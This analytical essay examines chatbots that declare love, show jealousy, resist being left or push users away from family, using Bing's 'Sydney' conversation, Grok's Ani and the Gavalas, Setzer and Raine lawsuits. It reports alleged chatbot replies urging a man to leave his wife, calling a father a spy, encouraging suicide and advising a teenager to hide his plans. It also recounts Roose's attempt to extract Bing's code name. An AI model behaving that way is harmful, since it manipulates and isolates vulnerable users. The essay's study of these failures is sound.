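# Chatbots that seek attachment from users or interfere in their relationships: evidence, causes and remedies

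## What the behaviour is and how it might be explained

Many people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on AI systems called large language models, as confidants, friends and romantic partners. Some use companion apps, which are sold for friendship or romance with an AI character, and others use general-purpose assistants. Both kinds of chatbot have declared love for users, objected to a user's spouse or friend, or pleaded with users not to leave, sometimes without being asked to. Relationship-seeking behaviour means replies that build or protect a bond with the user, such as declarations of affection, claims to have needs or pleas to stay.

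*Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (Conger, 2025) describes a married man, Carlos, who had been chatting four or five times a day with Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. He then pointed out that Ani was an AI companion and that this was real life, and the chatbot reacted as if he had insulted it. He deleted the chat history in August.

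Ani's instructions explain why it did not take the news of a marriage calmly. xAI is Ani's operator, meaning the company that deploys the model in a product and writes its standing instructions. 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* reproduces some of those instructions, which the journalist Casey Newton published in the week of Ani's launch. They cast the character as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship, with "an extremely jealous personality".

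Other cases are harder to explain. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chat logs. One man, whose companion ran on ChatGPT, wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It answered with a worry that he would stop talking to it once he got busy or his life improved. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so the operator is unlikely to have scripted it to act like a jealous girlfriend. The reply may have come from the girlfriend role in the conversation or from something in the model's training, and one exchange is not enough to tell which.

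### Four behaviours, and what they are not

A chatbot declares attachment when it professes love, claims to need the user or proposes a closer relationship. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study, who used Claude and Gemini, received an essay that ended by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing. Another woman's companion chatbot kept asking whether she really loved it, even after she said yes.

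Jealousy is displeasure at a rival. A companion on Character.AI, a platform where users write and share characters, asked a woman why she had "another man" when she mentioned her boyfriend. She began calling him her "boy best friend", which got a slightly better reception. (She did not share logs, so the wording is her recollection.)

Some chatbots resist when a user tries to end a conversation or the whole relationship. One Replika user had decided to delete the app, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. In the most serious case in the study, a Character.AI companion threatened to harm itself when the user broke up with it. The user was frightened despite knowing that no person was at risk.

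Finally, a chatbot may try to change the user's other relationships by influencing what the user does or believes about other people. Such interference and expressions of jealousy can each occur without the other. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts with teenage ages, found Grok endorsing the idea that friends were government plants and that real bonds exist only "between two awake minds like us". This does not sound jealous, but a teenager who believed it could lose friends.

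A chatbot has a relational goal if its replies repeatedly push toward a particular outcome for the user's bond with it or with other people. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion chatbot told a woman that her parents might not understand what a concert meant to her, and promised to stand by her. A friend might say the same, so this reply alone does not establish a relational goal. Only a run of such replies, all tending to put distance between her and her parents, would suggest one.

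A user's attachment is separate from the chatbot's behaviour, and it can occur even when the chatbot shows no warmth. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) codes users' messages to their companions for whether they seek comfort from the AI, defer to it on emotional questions, show distress about losing it or treat it as uniquely able to meet their needs. One Replika user asked for closeness that the chatbot failed to provide. When the user disclosed a spouse's infidelity, the chatbot replied with a question about the user's name, and the user angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

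Users and chatbots influence each other, so *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, treats the relationship as something they shape together. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests one way this happens. AI companions prompt an impulse to look after them, which the celebrities and objects people attach to rarely do. One would expect a chatbot's claim to need something to trigger that impulse.

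Ordinary warmth is harder to distinguish from attachment-seeking. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which offers design guidance for teenagers' AI companions, accepts warm replies that fit the user's situation. It advises against implying that the AI has needs the user must satisfy, and against using emotional replies to prolong a conversation. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar distinction into a scoring scheme. In its tests, a second language model plays a user who grows steadily more attached to a chatbot, and a judge scores each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond). On the measures of dependence, routine sympathy for a distressed user scores 1, while replies that encourage the user to rely on the chatbot score 2 or 3. A separate measure covers emotion that the chatbot introduces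 unasked, including distress when a session ends.

Even with those rules, where the boundary falls depends on who applies them. Singh and colleagues had two language models judge the same replies, and one gave a score of 0 to 52 per cent of turns and the other to 9 per cent. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than any count of "bad" replies.

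### How a chatbot produces a reply

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model until it is good at predicting how documents of every kind continue. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same conversation can go differently when someone reruns it.

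To continue a novel or a forum quarrel well, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author with a large repertoire of characters, or personas. A chatbot's persona is the character it presents in its replies, with a recognisable set of traits. Post-training then teaches the model to behave as an assistant or some other character. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one character from the repertoire, the helpful default known as the Assistant persona. They are unsure how complete this account is.

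Choices at this stage probably matter a great deal. Singh and colleagues tested eight models. The two from Anthropic reinforced the simulated user's attachment least, and the two from xAI reinforced it most. Larger and smaller models from the same company were more alike than models of similar size from different companies. The study compared finished models, so it cannot show which part of any company's training made the difference.

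When a company deploys the model, it gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt. Ani's jealousy was specified there. At every turn, the software gives the model the system prompt followed by the whole conversation so far, and the model continues that text. A declaration of love three turns back therefore counts as evidence about what sort of character is speaking. Singh and colleagues describe how this can escalate when the user goes slightly further, the chatbot accepts, and the accepted reply becomes the baseline for the next step.

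As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the opening instructions carry less weight as other text accumulates. An instruction to behave as a sober assistant can fade this way, and presumably so can an instruction to play an infatuated girlfriend.

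A new chat starts a new transcript, but that transcript may already include information from outside the chat. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If a chatbot resumes a romance in what looks like a fresh conversation, the first thing to check is whether the software gave it information about the earlier one.

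### Four explanations

The first explanation to rule out is operator design, because where it applies it may account for most of the behaviour. Operator design includes the system prompt, any training the company did to create a character, and the product around the model. Common Sense Media's testers found that Grok's companions came with push notifications, relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock clothing. While the woman with the jealous Character.AI companion was visiting her boyfriend's city, she got notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. A language model produces text only when software runs it, so some part of the product triggered those messages, whatever produced their wording.

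Outsiders seldom see an operator's instructions unless they leak, as they did when Grok's website exposed the prompts behind its personas (404 Media, *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas*). Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but they collected users' accounts and screenshots, which show what the chatbots wrote, so the companies' intentions have to be inferred. A companion's designer may also be another customer. A user created the companion that threatened self-harm, basing it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness.

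The remaining three explanations concern the model itself. The first is persona instability, mainly persona drift, in which a model moves away from the Assistant persona during a conversation without being asked to. *The Persona Selection Model* suggests this could happen because the model can still play other characters. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays the argument that post-training never defines the Assistant coherently, leaving the model to fill in an underspecified fictional character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the drift in models' activations, the numbers inside a model that represent the text it is processing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved models far from the Assistant, while coding and writing help barely did. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during long coding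 sessions.

Role-play capture occurs when a model keeps playing a character set by the user, operator or story after the user has stopped wanting the fiction or recognising it as fiction. The model is continuing the story as it would any other. For example, when a user who wants to break up writes "I'm leaving you" after a long romantic exchange, the model can treat the message as a cue for a dramatic scene.

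A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions to reach an end and tries different ones when the first fail. On this account, the chatbot makes jealous remarks, induces guilt and pleads in order to keep the user. The goal could belong to the persona, as a character in a novel has goals, or to the underlying model. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency outside the Assistant persona.

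These explanations can combine. An operator may write a possessive character, which the model then goes on playing after the user has had enough. Drift in a long, unhappy conversation may bring a lovelorn persona to the surface, and the transcript then holds it there as a role. And a persona that arrived by either route may, while it lasts, pursue an end with some persistence. They still lead one to expect different things when somebody changes the conditions:

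| | Operator design | Persona instability | Role-play capture | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Cues named in the instructions, or product events such as a user's absence; often from the first chat | Long emotional talk, or talk about the AI's nature; builds gradually | An earlier romance, character or story, or cues that resemble one | Anything that threatens or could strengthen the bond, whatever the topic |
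| Does it survive a change of subject or a refusal? | Yes, while the instructions stand | Tends to fade once talk turns practical | Often; a refusal can become part of the plot | Yes; replies work their way back to the bond |
| Does it stop when the user steps out of the fiction? | Only if the instructions allow it | No clear effect, since there was no agreed fiction | A hint may fail; an unmistakable exit should work | No; it continues outside the story |
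| Do means change when blocked? | Within the script | Not systematically | As the character's would in a story | Yes, including to means that do not suit the character |
| Does it recur on a rerun? | Yes, for any user with the same instructions | Some of the time, depending on length and topic | When the same story is set up, and rarely without it | Yes, even with different wording and setting |

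Ani's outburst continued after a refusal and after Carlos stepped out of the fiction. On the last three columns alone, this would count against role-play capture and in favour of a goal, but the published instructions rule out that inference. Repeating the conversation without those instructions would give some evidence about which explanation is right.

The row on blocked means is the most informative about goal-directedness and the easiest to misread. The companion that threatened self-harm had earlier called its user an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. This sequence of criticism, control and threat could come from a model trying different methods until one works, or from a model imitating the possessive men in many novels, without pursuing a goal. To distinguish the two, a tester has to block the in-character moves and see whether the model pursues the same result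 in another way.

When a conversation is rerun to find out what caused the behaviour, the chatbot's memory must be off so that the earlier conversation doesn't affect the new one. Replies also vary by chance, so a single rerun is weak evidence, whether or not the behaviour recurs. A test should therefore compare how often the behaviour occurs over many runs, with and without the suspected cause. Singh and colleagues ran each combination of model, simulated user and type of pressure five times, and included a control in which the user did not escalate.

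### "High attachment anxiety" as a trait

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain where this kind of behaviour comes from and what it does to people. It links each trait of a companion to possible causes and harms. One trait is high attachment anxiety, a term borrowed from the psychology of human relationships. A companion with this trait is excessively needy, manipulates the user's emotions when the user engages with others, and turns hostile when the user seems unavailable. It might send frequent anxious messages, express distress about the user's time offline or react badly to any mention of other people. The trait therefore combines claims of need, jealousy, resistance to the user leaving and interference in the user's relationships.

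Several proposed causes lie in how operators design their products. Commercial incentives can lead them to put engagement ahead of well-being, and short design cycles leave little time to test how attachment develops. Without settled norms, developers face less pressure to build safeguards. Constant availability lets a possessive companion do more than a possessive human could. Designing a companion to be believable, so that users suspend disbelief about its feelings, may also make it act insecure. Training data may contribute too, since online writing and fiction contain many jealous lovers, and this explanation fits persona instability and role-play capture equally well. Some users also choose insecure, controlling characters because they like them. Designers who give users what they choose serve what Knox and colleagues call first-order agency, but this may conflict with what those users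 would want on reflection.

The remaining cause is a misaligned optimisation objective. Training that rewards engagement may lead a companion chatbot to adopt the tactics of an insecure partner. Of the causes, this one comes closest to the chatbot pursuing a goal, but rewarding clingy replies could also teach a model to give them out of habit, without any goal.

Users may cut back their social lives to avoid a bad reaction from the companion, which reduces their autonomy and weakens their human relationships. Constantly reassuring the companion is tiring. Young users may learn a poor model of relationships, and people across a population may come to influence one another less. Knox and colleagues also list death as a harm, relying on press coverage of one teenager's suicide. They write that isolation and dependency "appear to have contributed" to it.

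Under one definition, something counts as harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would be either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is a demanding standard, since a companion could leave someone better off than having none and still count as harmful. In the example given of a better design, the companion tells a user to enjoy the time with friends and that it will be there afterwards.

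Knox and colleagues do not test any of these causal links. They call the mapping speculative, present each link as a hypothesis for later work, including randomised trials, and list a trait if they find it plausibly harmful. They cite a related experiment relevant to one link, in which people left a small robot switched on more often when it fearfully objected to being turned off. This supports the idea that a machine's plea can change what a person does, but it is not evidence that companions learn to plead because pleading works.

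Their examples of the trait also come from different situations. One is a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend", whose users should expect possessiveness. Another is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a reporter in 2023 that he did not love his wife.

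## Single conversations: Bing in 2023 and the lawsuits since

Bing told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, that he did not love his wife. On 14 February 2023 he had spent two hours talking with the chat feature of Microsoft's new Bing search engine, which ran on an OpenAI model and was open only to a small group of testers. His column, which The Irish Times also ran as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why*, recounts the conversation in order and includes what he did to provoke the replies. Readers can therefore check the four explanations against each stage of the conversation.

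### Two hours with Bing

Roose began by asking the chatbot its name, and it answered that it was a chat mode of Bing. He then asked for its internal code name and operating instructions, which were already online. The chatbot, still in its Assistant persona, kept to the operator's rules and politely declined.

After the chatbot had talked about abilities it wished it had, Roose introduced the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche where people hide their darkest desires. He had to press before it would play along. It then said that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. Roose had asked for a character with dark desires and the model supplied one, though the lines look like a confession when quoted alone.

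The evidence from this stage favours role-play as the explanation. It was not yet role-play capture, because the user still wanted the game, and it was not persona drift, because drift is movement that nobody asked for. But *The Assistant Axis* later measured models moving away from the Assistant in long conversations of this sort, about an AI's hidden nature, so the shadow-self prompt may have started role-play and drift at the same time.

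The answers got darker as Roose kept asking. When he asked what the shadow self would do if no action were too extreme, the chatbot described catastrophic crimes, and then a generic error replaced the message. Roose took this to be Microsoft's safety filter. By his account, the love messages that came later were not removed in this way. Microsoft had apparently prepared for talk of weapons but not of love, so it probably did not design the romance.

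After about an hour, the chatbot said its secret was that its name was really Sydney, the code name it had declined to give at the start. Persona instability predicts this sort of failure, in which a rule that holds in the first few messages gives way later. Role-play also predicts it, because a character that has spent an hour describing its hidden self is likely to have a secret to tell, and the model had a real one available. Operator design explains where the name came from but not why the chatbot revealed it.

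It then wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." Roose describes this as coming out of nowhere, and it is the hardest step to explain. Nobody had set up a romance, so a narrow version of role-play capture, in which the model goes on playing a part the user assigned, does not fit well. A broader version does fit, because the story so far was about a trapped machine that longed to be alive and was confiding in a sympathetic human, and fiction has many such machines that fall in love. Roose suggests that the model may have been drawing on such science fiction. Persona instability fits the timing, since the conversation was long and personal, though one would expect a more gradual build-up. A goal of winning his affection cannot be ruled out, but a single declaration is not evidence of one.

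For much of the next hour he tried to change the subject and told the chatbot that he was happily married, but it kept returning to love and asking him to declare his own. This counts against persona drift as the only explanation, since drift should weaken when the user stops encouraging it. Role-play capture fits, because a refusal can easily become part of a love story, but the behavior would fit equally well if the chatbot had a goal.

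The chatbot made its claims about Roose's marriage in reply to these refusals. "You're married, but you don't love your spouse," it wrote. Roose answered that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot replied that he was not happily married and that the dinner had been boring. It also tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Repeatedly pushing him to end his marriage amounts to pursuing a relational goal.

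Whether the system was goal-directed depends on how it responded when a method failed. In the messages Roose quotes, its method hardly changed. When he supplied a fact, the chatbot asserted the opposite, for example that his dinner had been dull. It did not offer him anything or look for a weak point in the marriage. Flat contradiction is a poor way to win someone over, but an obsessive lover in a bad thriller might talk that way, so the messages slightly favour role-play capture as the explanation.

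Near the end of the conversation, Roose asked for help buying a rake to see whether the chatbot could go back to being a search assistant. It listed what to consider and gave him links. Then it returned to the subject of love, and in its last message of the night it asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it.

The exchange about the rake is the most informative part of the conversation. The Assistant persona was evidently still available, and one practical question was enough to bring it back, as persona instability predicts. Role-play capture predicts the later return to love, because the hour of romance was still in the transcript. A goal-directed system would also have returned to love, but Roose describes an ordinary, dutiful answer about the rake, where such a system might have been expected to use the question to pursue its goal, for example by asking whose garden the rake was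 for.

The most likely explanation is that a provoked drift put an infatuated character into the transcript and role-play capture then kept it there. Two tests could have supported or undermined this explanation. Roose could have told the chatbot plainly that the story was over, which should end role-play capture, but he does not report doing so. He mentions that he could also have cleared the conversation and started again, but he continued because he was curious about what the chatbot would do next.

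### What Microsoft said

Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, the next day. Scott said he did not know why Bing had declared its love. He suggested that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, since most testers' chats were shorter and more focused. He said of language models in general that "the further you try to tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further it moves from reality. He also said that Microsoft might experiment with limits on conversation length, and the company soon imposed some.

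Scott's suggestion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the cause, because a long conversation gives a persona more time to drift and also gives a story more time to develop. Microsoft could have tested whether length was the problem by running long conversations about ordinary subjects and checking for declarations of love. To test whether the story was the problem, it could have done the same with short conversations that opened with the shadow self.

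Scott also told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had already had some warning from outside the lab. It had tested an earlier chatbot called Sydney with users in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was rude and insulting. The complaint suggested that the chatbot's polite persona could fail in ordinary use, although it did not predict that the chatbot would express love to a user, as it did to Roose.

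Bing argued with or threatened other testers in February 2023. This variety is weak evidence that it had no settled goal of winning users' affection, because a system with that goal should have sought affection from more of them. The variety is consistent with an unstable persona that could turn into different characters depending on what the user said.

### Gavalas v. Google

The later cases are harder to assess because most public information about them comes from lawsuits. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida who was going through a divorce, began using Google's general-purpose assistant Gemini in August 2025 for tasks such as shopping and travel. He died by suicide on 2 October. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California.

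The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* follows the complaint's version of events. On 12 August Gavalas started using Gemini Live, a voice feature that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". The next day Gemini gained a memory of past conversations. Two days later he upgraded to a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the complaint, the chatbot then adopted a persona he had not asked for and talked as if they were a couple deeply in love. It called him its king and husband, called itself his queen, and told him their bond was "the only thing that's real".

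The complaint also alleges that Gemini interfered in Gavalas's family relationships by telling him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports a further allegation that Gemini told him to cut off contact with his father. Gavalas worked with his father at the father's business until he abruptly quit in late September. The timing suggests a link, but it does not show that he quit because of the chatbot's claims.

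In August, Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were in a role-playing experience. The complaint quotes Gemini as answering "No", and Chow adds that it allegedly called his question a "classic dissociation response". If the quotation is accurate and complete, Gemini treated his doubt as a symptom.

The sources disagree about who started the persona. The complaint attributes it to Gemini, and AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, citing the complaint, says the chatbot began calling itself "Xia" after the upgrade. But a Wall Street Journal reporter who had read chat transcripts wrote that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, in a report republished by To Vima. According to the report, Gemini first sympathised with him about his wife, the two then discussed whether AI could be sentient, and Gemini began to call him its husband as the conversations grew longer and deeper. Even the family's lawyer, Jay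 Edelson, told Chow that Gavalas was soon calling Gemini "Xia".

Part of this conflict may come from treating who named the chatbot and who started the romance as the same question. Gavalas could have named it, as the transcripts apparently show, without asking it to be his wife, and Gemini could still have written the first romantic line, as the complaint alleges. The logs fill about 2,000 printed pages and should show who wrote what first, but the complaint doesn't reproduce them in full.

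In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathies, acknowledges that its models are not perfect, and says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A Google spokesperson also told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play.

The transcripts partly support Google. According to the Journal's report, Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model in a fictitious role play, and at times it tried to end the conversation. NDTV reports at least 12 attempts to intervene. The story resumed each time. These reminders are probably the best evidence in the case that Gemini did not have a goal of keeping him engaged, since a system with that goal would have little reason to expose the fiction or try to leave.

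But it would not have been enough for Gemini to tell Gavalas that it was an AI. In this story the wife *was* an AI, allegedly a fully sentient one in digital captivity, so "I am an AI" was in character. Only a reminder that the story was made up could contradict it. Even that seems to have worked only briefly, and the published reports do not make clear who restarted the story each time. If Gemini restarted it, rather than following Gavalas back into it, the case for role-play capture is stronger and Google's answer is weaker.

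Google's description and the family's are compatible, because Google describes what the model was doing and the family describes what Gavalas believed. Together they describe role-play capture. If that is what happened, the alleged "No" is unsurprising, because characters in a story do not normally know that they are in one.

One part of the complaint looks more like goal-directedness, because Gemini allegedly pursued the same end by changing means. It allegedly sent Gavalas on "missions" to obtain a robot body so that the two could be together. The first was to intercept a truck, which never came. The second was to enter a storage room, but the door code did not work. Gemini then allegedly told him that they could be united only if he left his own body, and encouraged him toward suicide. But the truck and the code seem to have been Gemini's inventions. Sending someone to fetch an imaginary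 body would not help a system that was really trying to acquire one. A system continuing a thriller, however, would need a new plot whenever the last one ran out.

The complaint alleges that the product Google built around the model is designed to follow instructions and stay in character at the expense of safety, and that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for sensitive content without restricting it. Unlike in the Ani case, nobody has alleged that the company wrote the character, Xia. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Chow that the new memory feature may have been a factor, because safeguards seem to weaken as conversations lengthen. However, the voice feature, the memory feature and the new model all arrived within about three days, so the sequence of events cannot show which of them mattered.

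The court had not ruled on any of these allegations when Google and Alphabet moved to dismiss the suit on 15 May 2026. According to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026), the companies argue that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product liability law, and that the father has given no basis for his unfair competition claims. A court could accept these legal arguments without deciding who began the persona or why the model kept it up.

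### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, particularly Daenerys Targaryen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described a companion that engaged in sexual role-play, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She alleged that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him it was not human. KION reports that the suit also alleged the relationship caused him to withdraw from his family.

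A declaration of love is much less puzzling here than it was from Bing, because Character.AI offers its users fictional characters and this one was playing its role. Operator design and ordinary role-play explain the romance without any drift, but they don't explain why the fiction continued when the conversation turned to a child's safety.

According to the Associated Press (2026), screenshots of the final exchange show the chatbot telling Setzer that it loved him and urging him to "come home to me as soon as possible". In Garcia's account, he then asked what would happen if he could come home right away. In a romance those words describe a reunion, but from a boy who had spoken of suicide they could also refer to killing himself, which is how his mother understands them. A model continuing the love story would write about a reunion whether or not anything in it represented the other meaning.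 The exchange is therefore strong evidence of a dangerous failure but weak evidence of an intention to isolate or harm him.

Character.AI said it would fight the case and that it had safety features for minors, including measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The article also reports that Judge Anne Conway let the suit proceed in May 2025. She found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that constitutional free speech protections barred it. Google, also a defendant, said it strongly disagreed.

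The parties later settled. Conway confirmed the dismissal in an order of 7 January 2026, and Legal Newsline reports that few details of the settlement became public. The case never went to trial, and the settlement didn't establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer to withdraw from his family. Character.AI has since changed its rules for minors.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The case of Adam Raine is a useful contrast because it involves no romance and no obvious fiction. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, after his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT "actively worked to displace" his connections with his family to deepen his engagement.

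In the complaint's main example, Raine wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It added that it had seen everything, including his darkest thoughts, and was still his friend.

Besides offering comfort, this reply ranks a relationship that Raine had just described as close below his relationship with the chatbot, and gives him a reason. In effect, it interferes in Raine's relationship with his brother without expressing jealousy. An unhappy teenager could easily believe the reason because it was partly true, since Raine had probably told the chatbot things that he had not told his brother.

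A single reply like this could come from a model overdoing its sympathy, so the pattern across conversations matters more. The entry *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes a mixed pattern. ChatGPT repeatedly advised Raine to seek help, and it consistently told him to get medical attention after he harmed himself one day in March 2025. A few hours later, it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. When he said he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and step in, ChatGPT told him to hide it.

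The good advice does not prove that the system had no goal of isolating him. A system protecting its place in his life could recommend a doctor and still discourage him from confiding in his mother, because a doctor does not compete for a teenager's confidence the way a mother does. But a model that simply went along with whatever he seemed to feel at the time would produce the same mixture, urging treatment in an emergency and secrecy when he was ashamed. The two explanations would lead to different replies when he was inclined to talk to his family, because a model that went along with him would then have encouraged it. His wish for his family to step in was one such occasion, and the reported reply went against it. This detail is the hardest in the case to reconcile with the innocent explanation, though it is still one exchange from several months of conversation.

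Role-play capture explains little here, unless "the only friend who understands" counts as a role. Persona instability is a plausible cause, since the conversations were long and emotional. The Raines blame operator design. In their suit, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), they describe ChatGPT as "cultivating a relationship with Adam" and separating him from the people he relied on offline. ChatGPT's quoted replies are consistent with that charge but cannot show what OpenAI was trying to achieve when it trained the model.

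OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. Chow reports that the company later denied liability and argued that Raine had "misused" the chatbot. That defence concerns responsibility and does not explain why the model wrote what it did. In March 2026 Edelson, who also acts for the Gavalas family, was still representing the parents.

### What one case can show

A single well-documented conversation can establish that something happens. Before February 2023, people could reasonably doubt that a large company's search engine would tell a user to leave his wife. One transcript removed that doubt, regardless of how many other conversations were ordinary.

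A transcript can also show the order of events. Bing talked about its hidden nature before it declared love. In the Journal's account of the Gavalas transcripts, sympathy about a failing marriage came first, then talk about AI sentience, then the romance. Both sequences are consistent with persona instability, and neither user began by asking for a lover.

The order of events does not establish the cause. Many people must have asked chatbots whether they are conscious and received dull answers that went unreported. Without those conversations, we cannot tell whether such talk makes a declaration of love likely or only slightly less rare. We also cannot estimate how often these cases occur. Five known cases would be alarming among a thousand long conversations, but far less so among a hundred million.

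Within each case, the plaintiff and the company also select the messages that help their own side. Someone who had read only the early accounts of the Gavalas complaint would know about the alleged "No" but might not know that Gemini had at other times called the story fictitious. Google's statement mentioned the hotline but not the king and queen.

The cases that become public are not independent of one another either. Edelson represents the Gavalas family, the Raines and the heirs of Suzanne Adams (Fortune, 2026). Adams was killed in Connecticut by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Fortune (2025) reports that Soelberg and the chatbot had professed love for each other, but that the chats he posted online contain no specific discussion of the killing. According to the Online Journalism Awards, a local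 resident's tip led the Journal's reporter to the Soelberg story, and her coverage brought in the tip that led to Gavalas.

Each publicised case makes similar ones easier to find, so the collected cases can make the behaviour look more uniform than it is. There is nothing improper about how this happens. Reporters follow tips, and families go to lawyers who have handled similar cases. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, openly states in its *Litigation Case Study* that it advised the Raines' lawyers. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a law firm's page about a newer suit over Gemini, includes a form for parents who think a school computer has hurt their child.

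The bias can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Lawsuits mostly follow deaths and other grave injuries, and they need surviving chat logs and a relative who looks for them. Joel Gavalas found his son's logs by searching his son's computer about two weeks after the death. If a chatbot talked someone out of a friendship or made a marriage slightly worse, there would be no case to file, and the user might never blame the chatbot. To find out how common such harm is, researchers need conversations that weren't selected by outcome.

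## Chat logs from general-purpose assistants

A person's complete chat logs are better evidence than the excerpts in a lawsuit, because neither side has picked the messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

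The logs were still selected by outcome. Some people answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The researchers then left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Two people's logs make up nearly half of the messages, and one conversation has 5,067.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

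After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for behavior such as a chatbot expressing romantic interest or a user expressing isolation. The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, scored each one from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, using the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 (9 for some codes) counted as a yes.

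Human raters then labelled 560 of the messages. For each code, they saw ten that the model had marked yes and ten chosen at random. The model agreed with the majority of three raters 77.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more (0.613 on a similar measure), so part of the difficulty is that the codes call for judgement.

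Kappa differed greatly between the codes in these averages. It was 0.898 for the chatbot's romantic interest and 0.886 for its claims of sentience, but only 0.028 for its expressions of friendship, where the model did barely better than chance. Each figure is based on only 20 messages, but the findings about romance are still much more trustworthy than any about friendship.

Moore and colleagues report in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The lower figure may count only users with at least five messages that the model labelled as romantic interest, since the appendix lists 15 such users. The other four presumably had between one and four. Fifteen is the safer figure because human raters rejected three of the 12 messages they checked with this label, so a user with only one or two may not have expressed romantic interest at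 all.

One code comes close to measuring interference in the user's other relationships. It applies only when the chatbot explicitly claims a connection with the user that other people lack, so "I'm the only one who gets you" counts but "You're my everything" does not. The model applied the code to 19,940 messages, nearly a tenth of the chatbots' messages, and 17 of the 19 users received at least five. The raters rejected four of the 11 they checked, so the true total may be about a third lower. The reply that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine about his brother would probably qualify.

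However, a chatbot can claim to understand someone uniquely without asking them to act on that claim. None of the 28 codes covers jealousy, pleas to stay or advice to leave a partner, so it is unknown how often these behaviours occur in the logs.

### What "7.4 times" means

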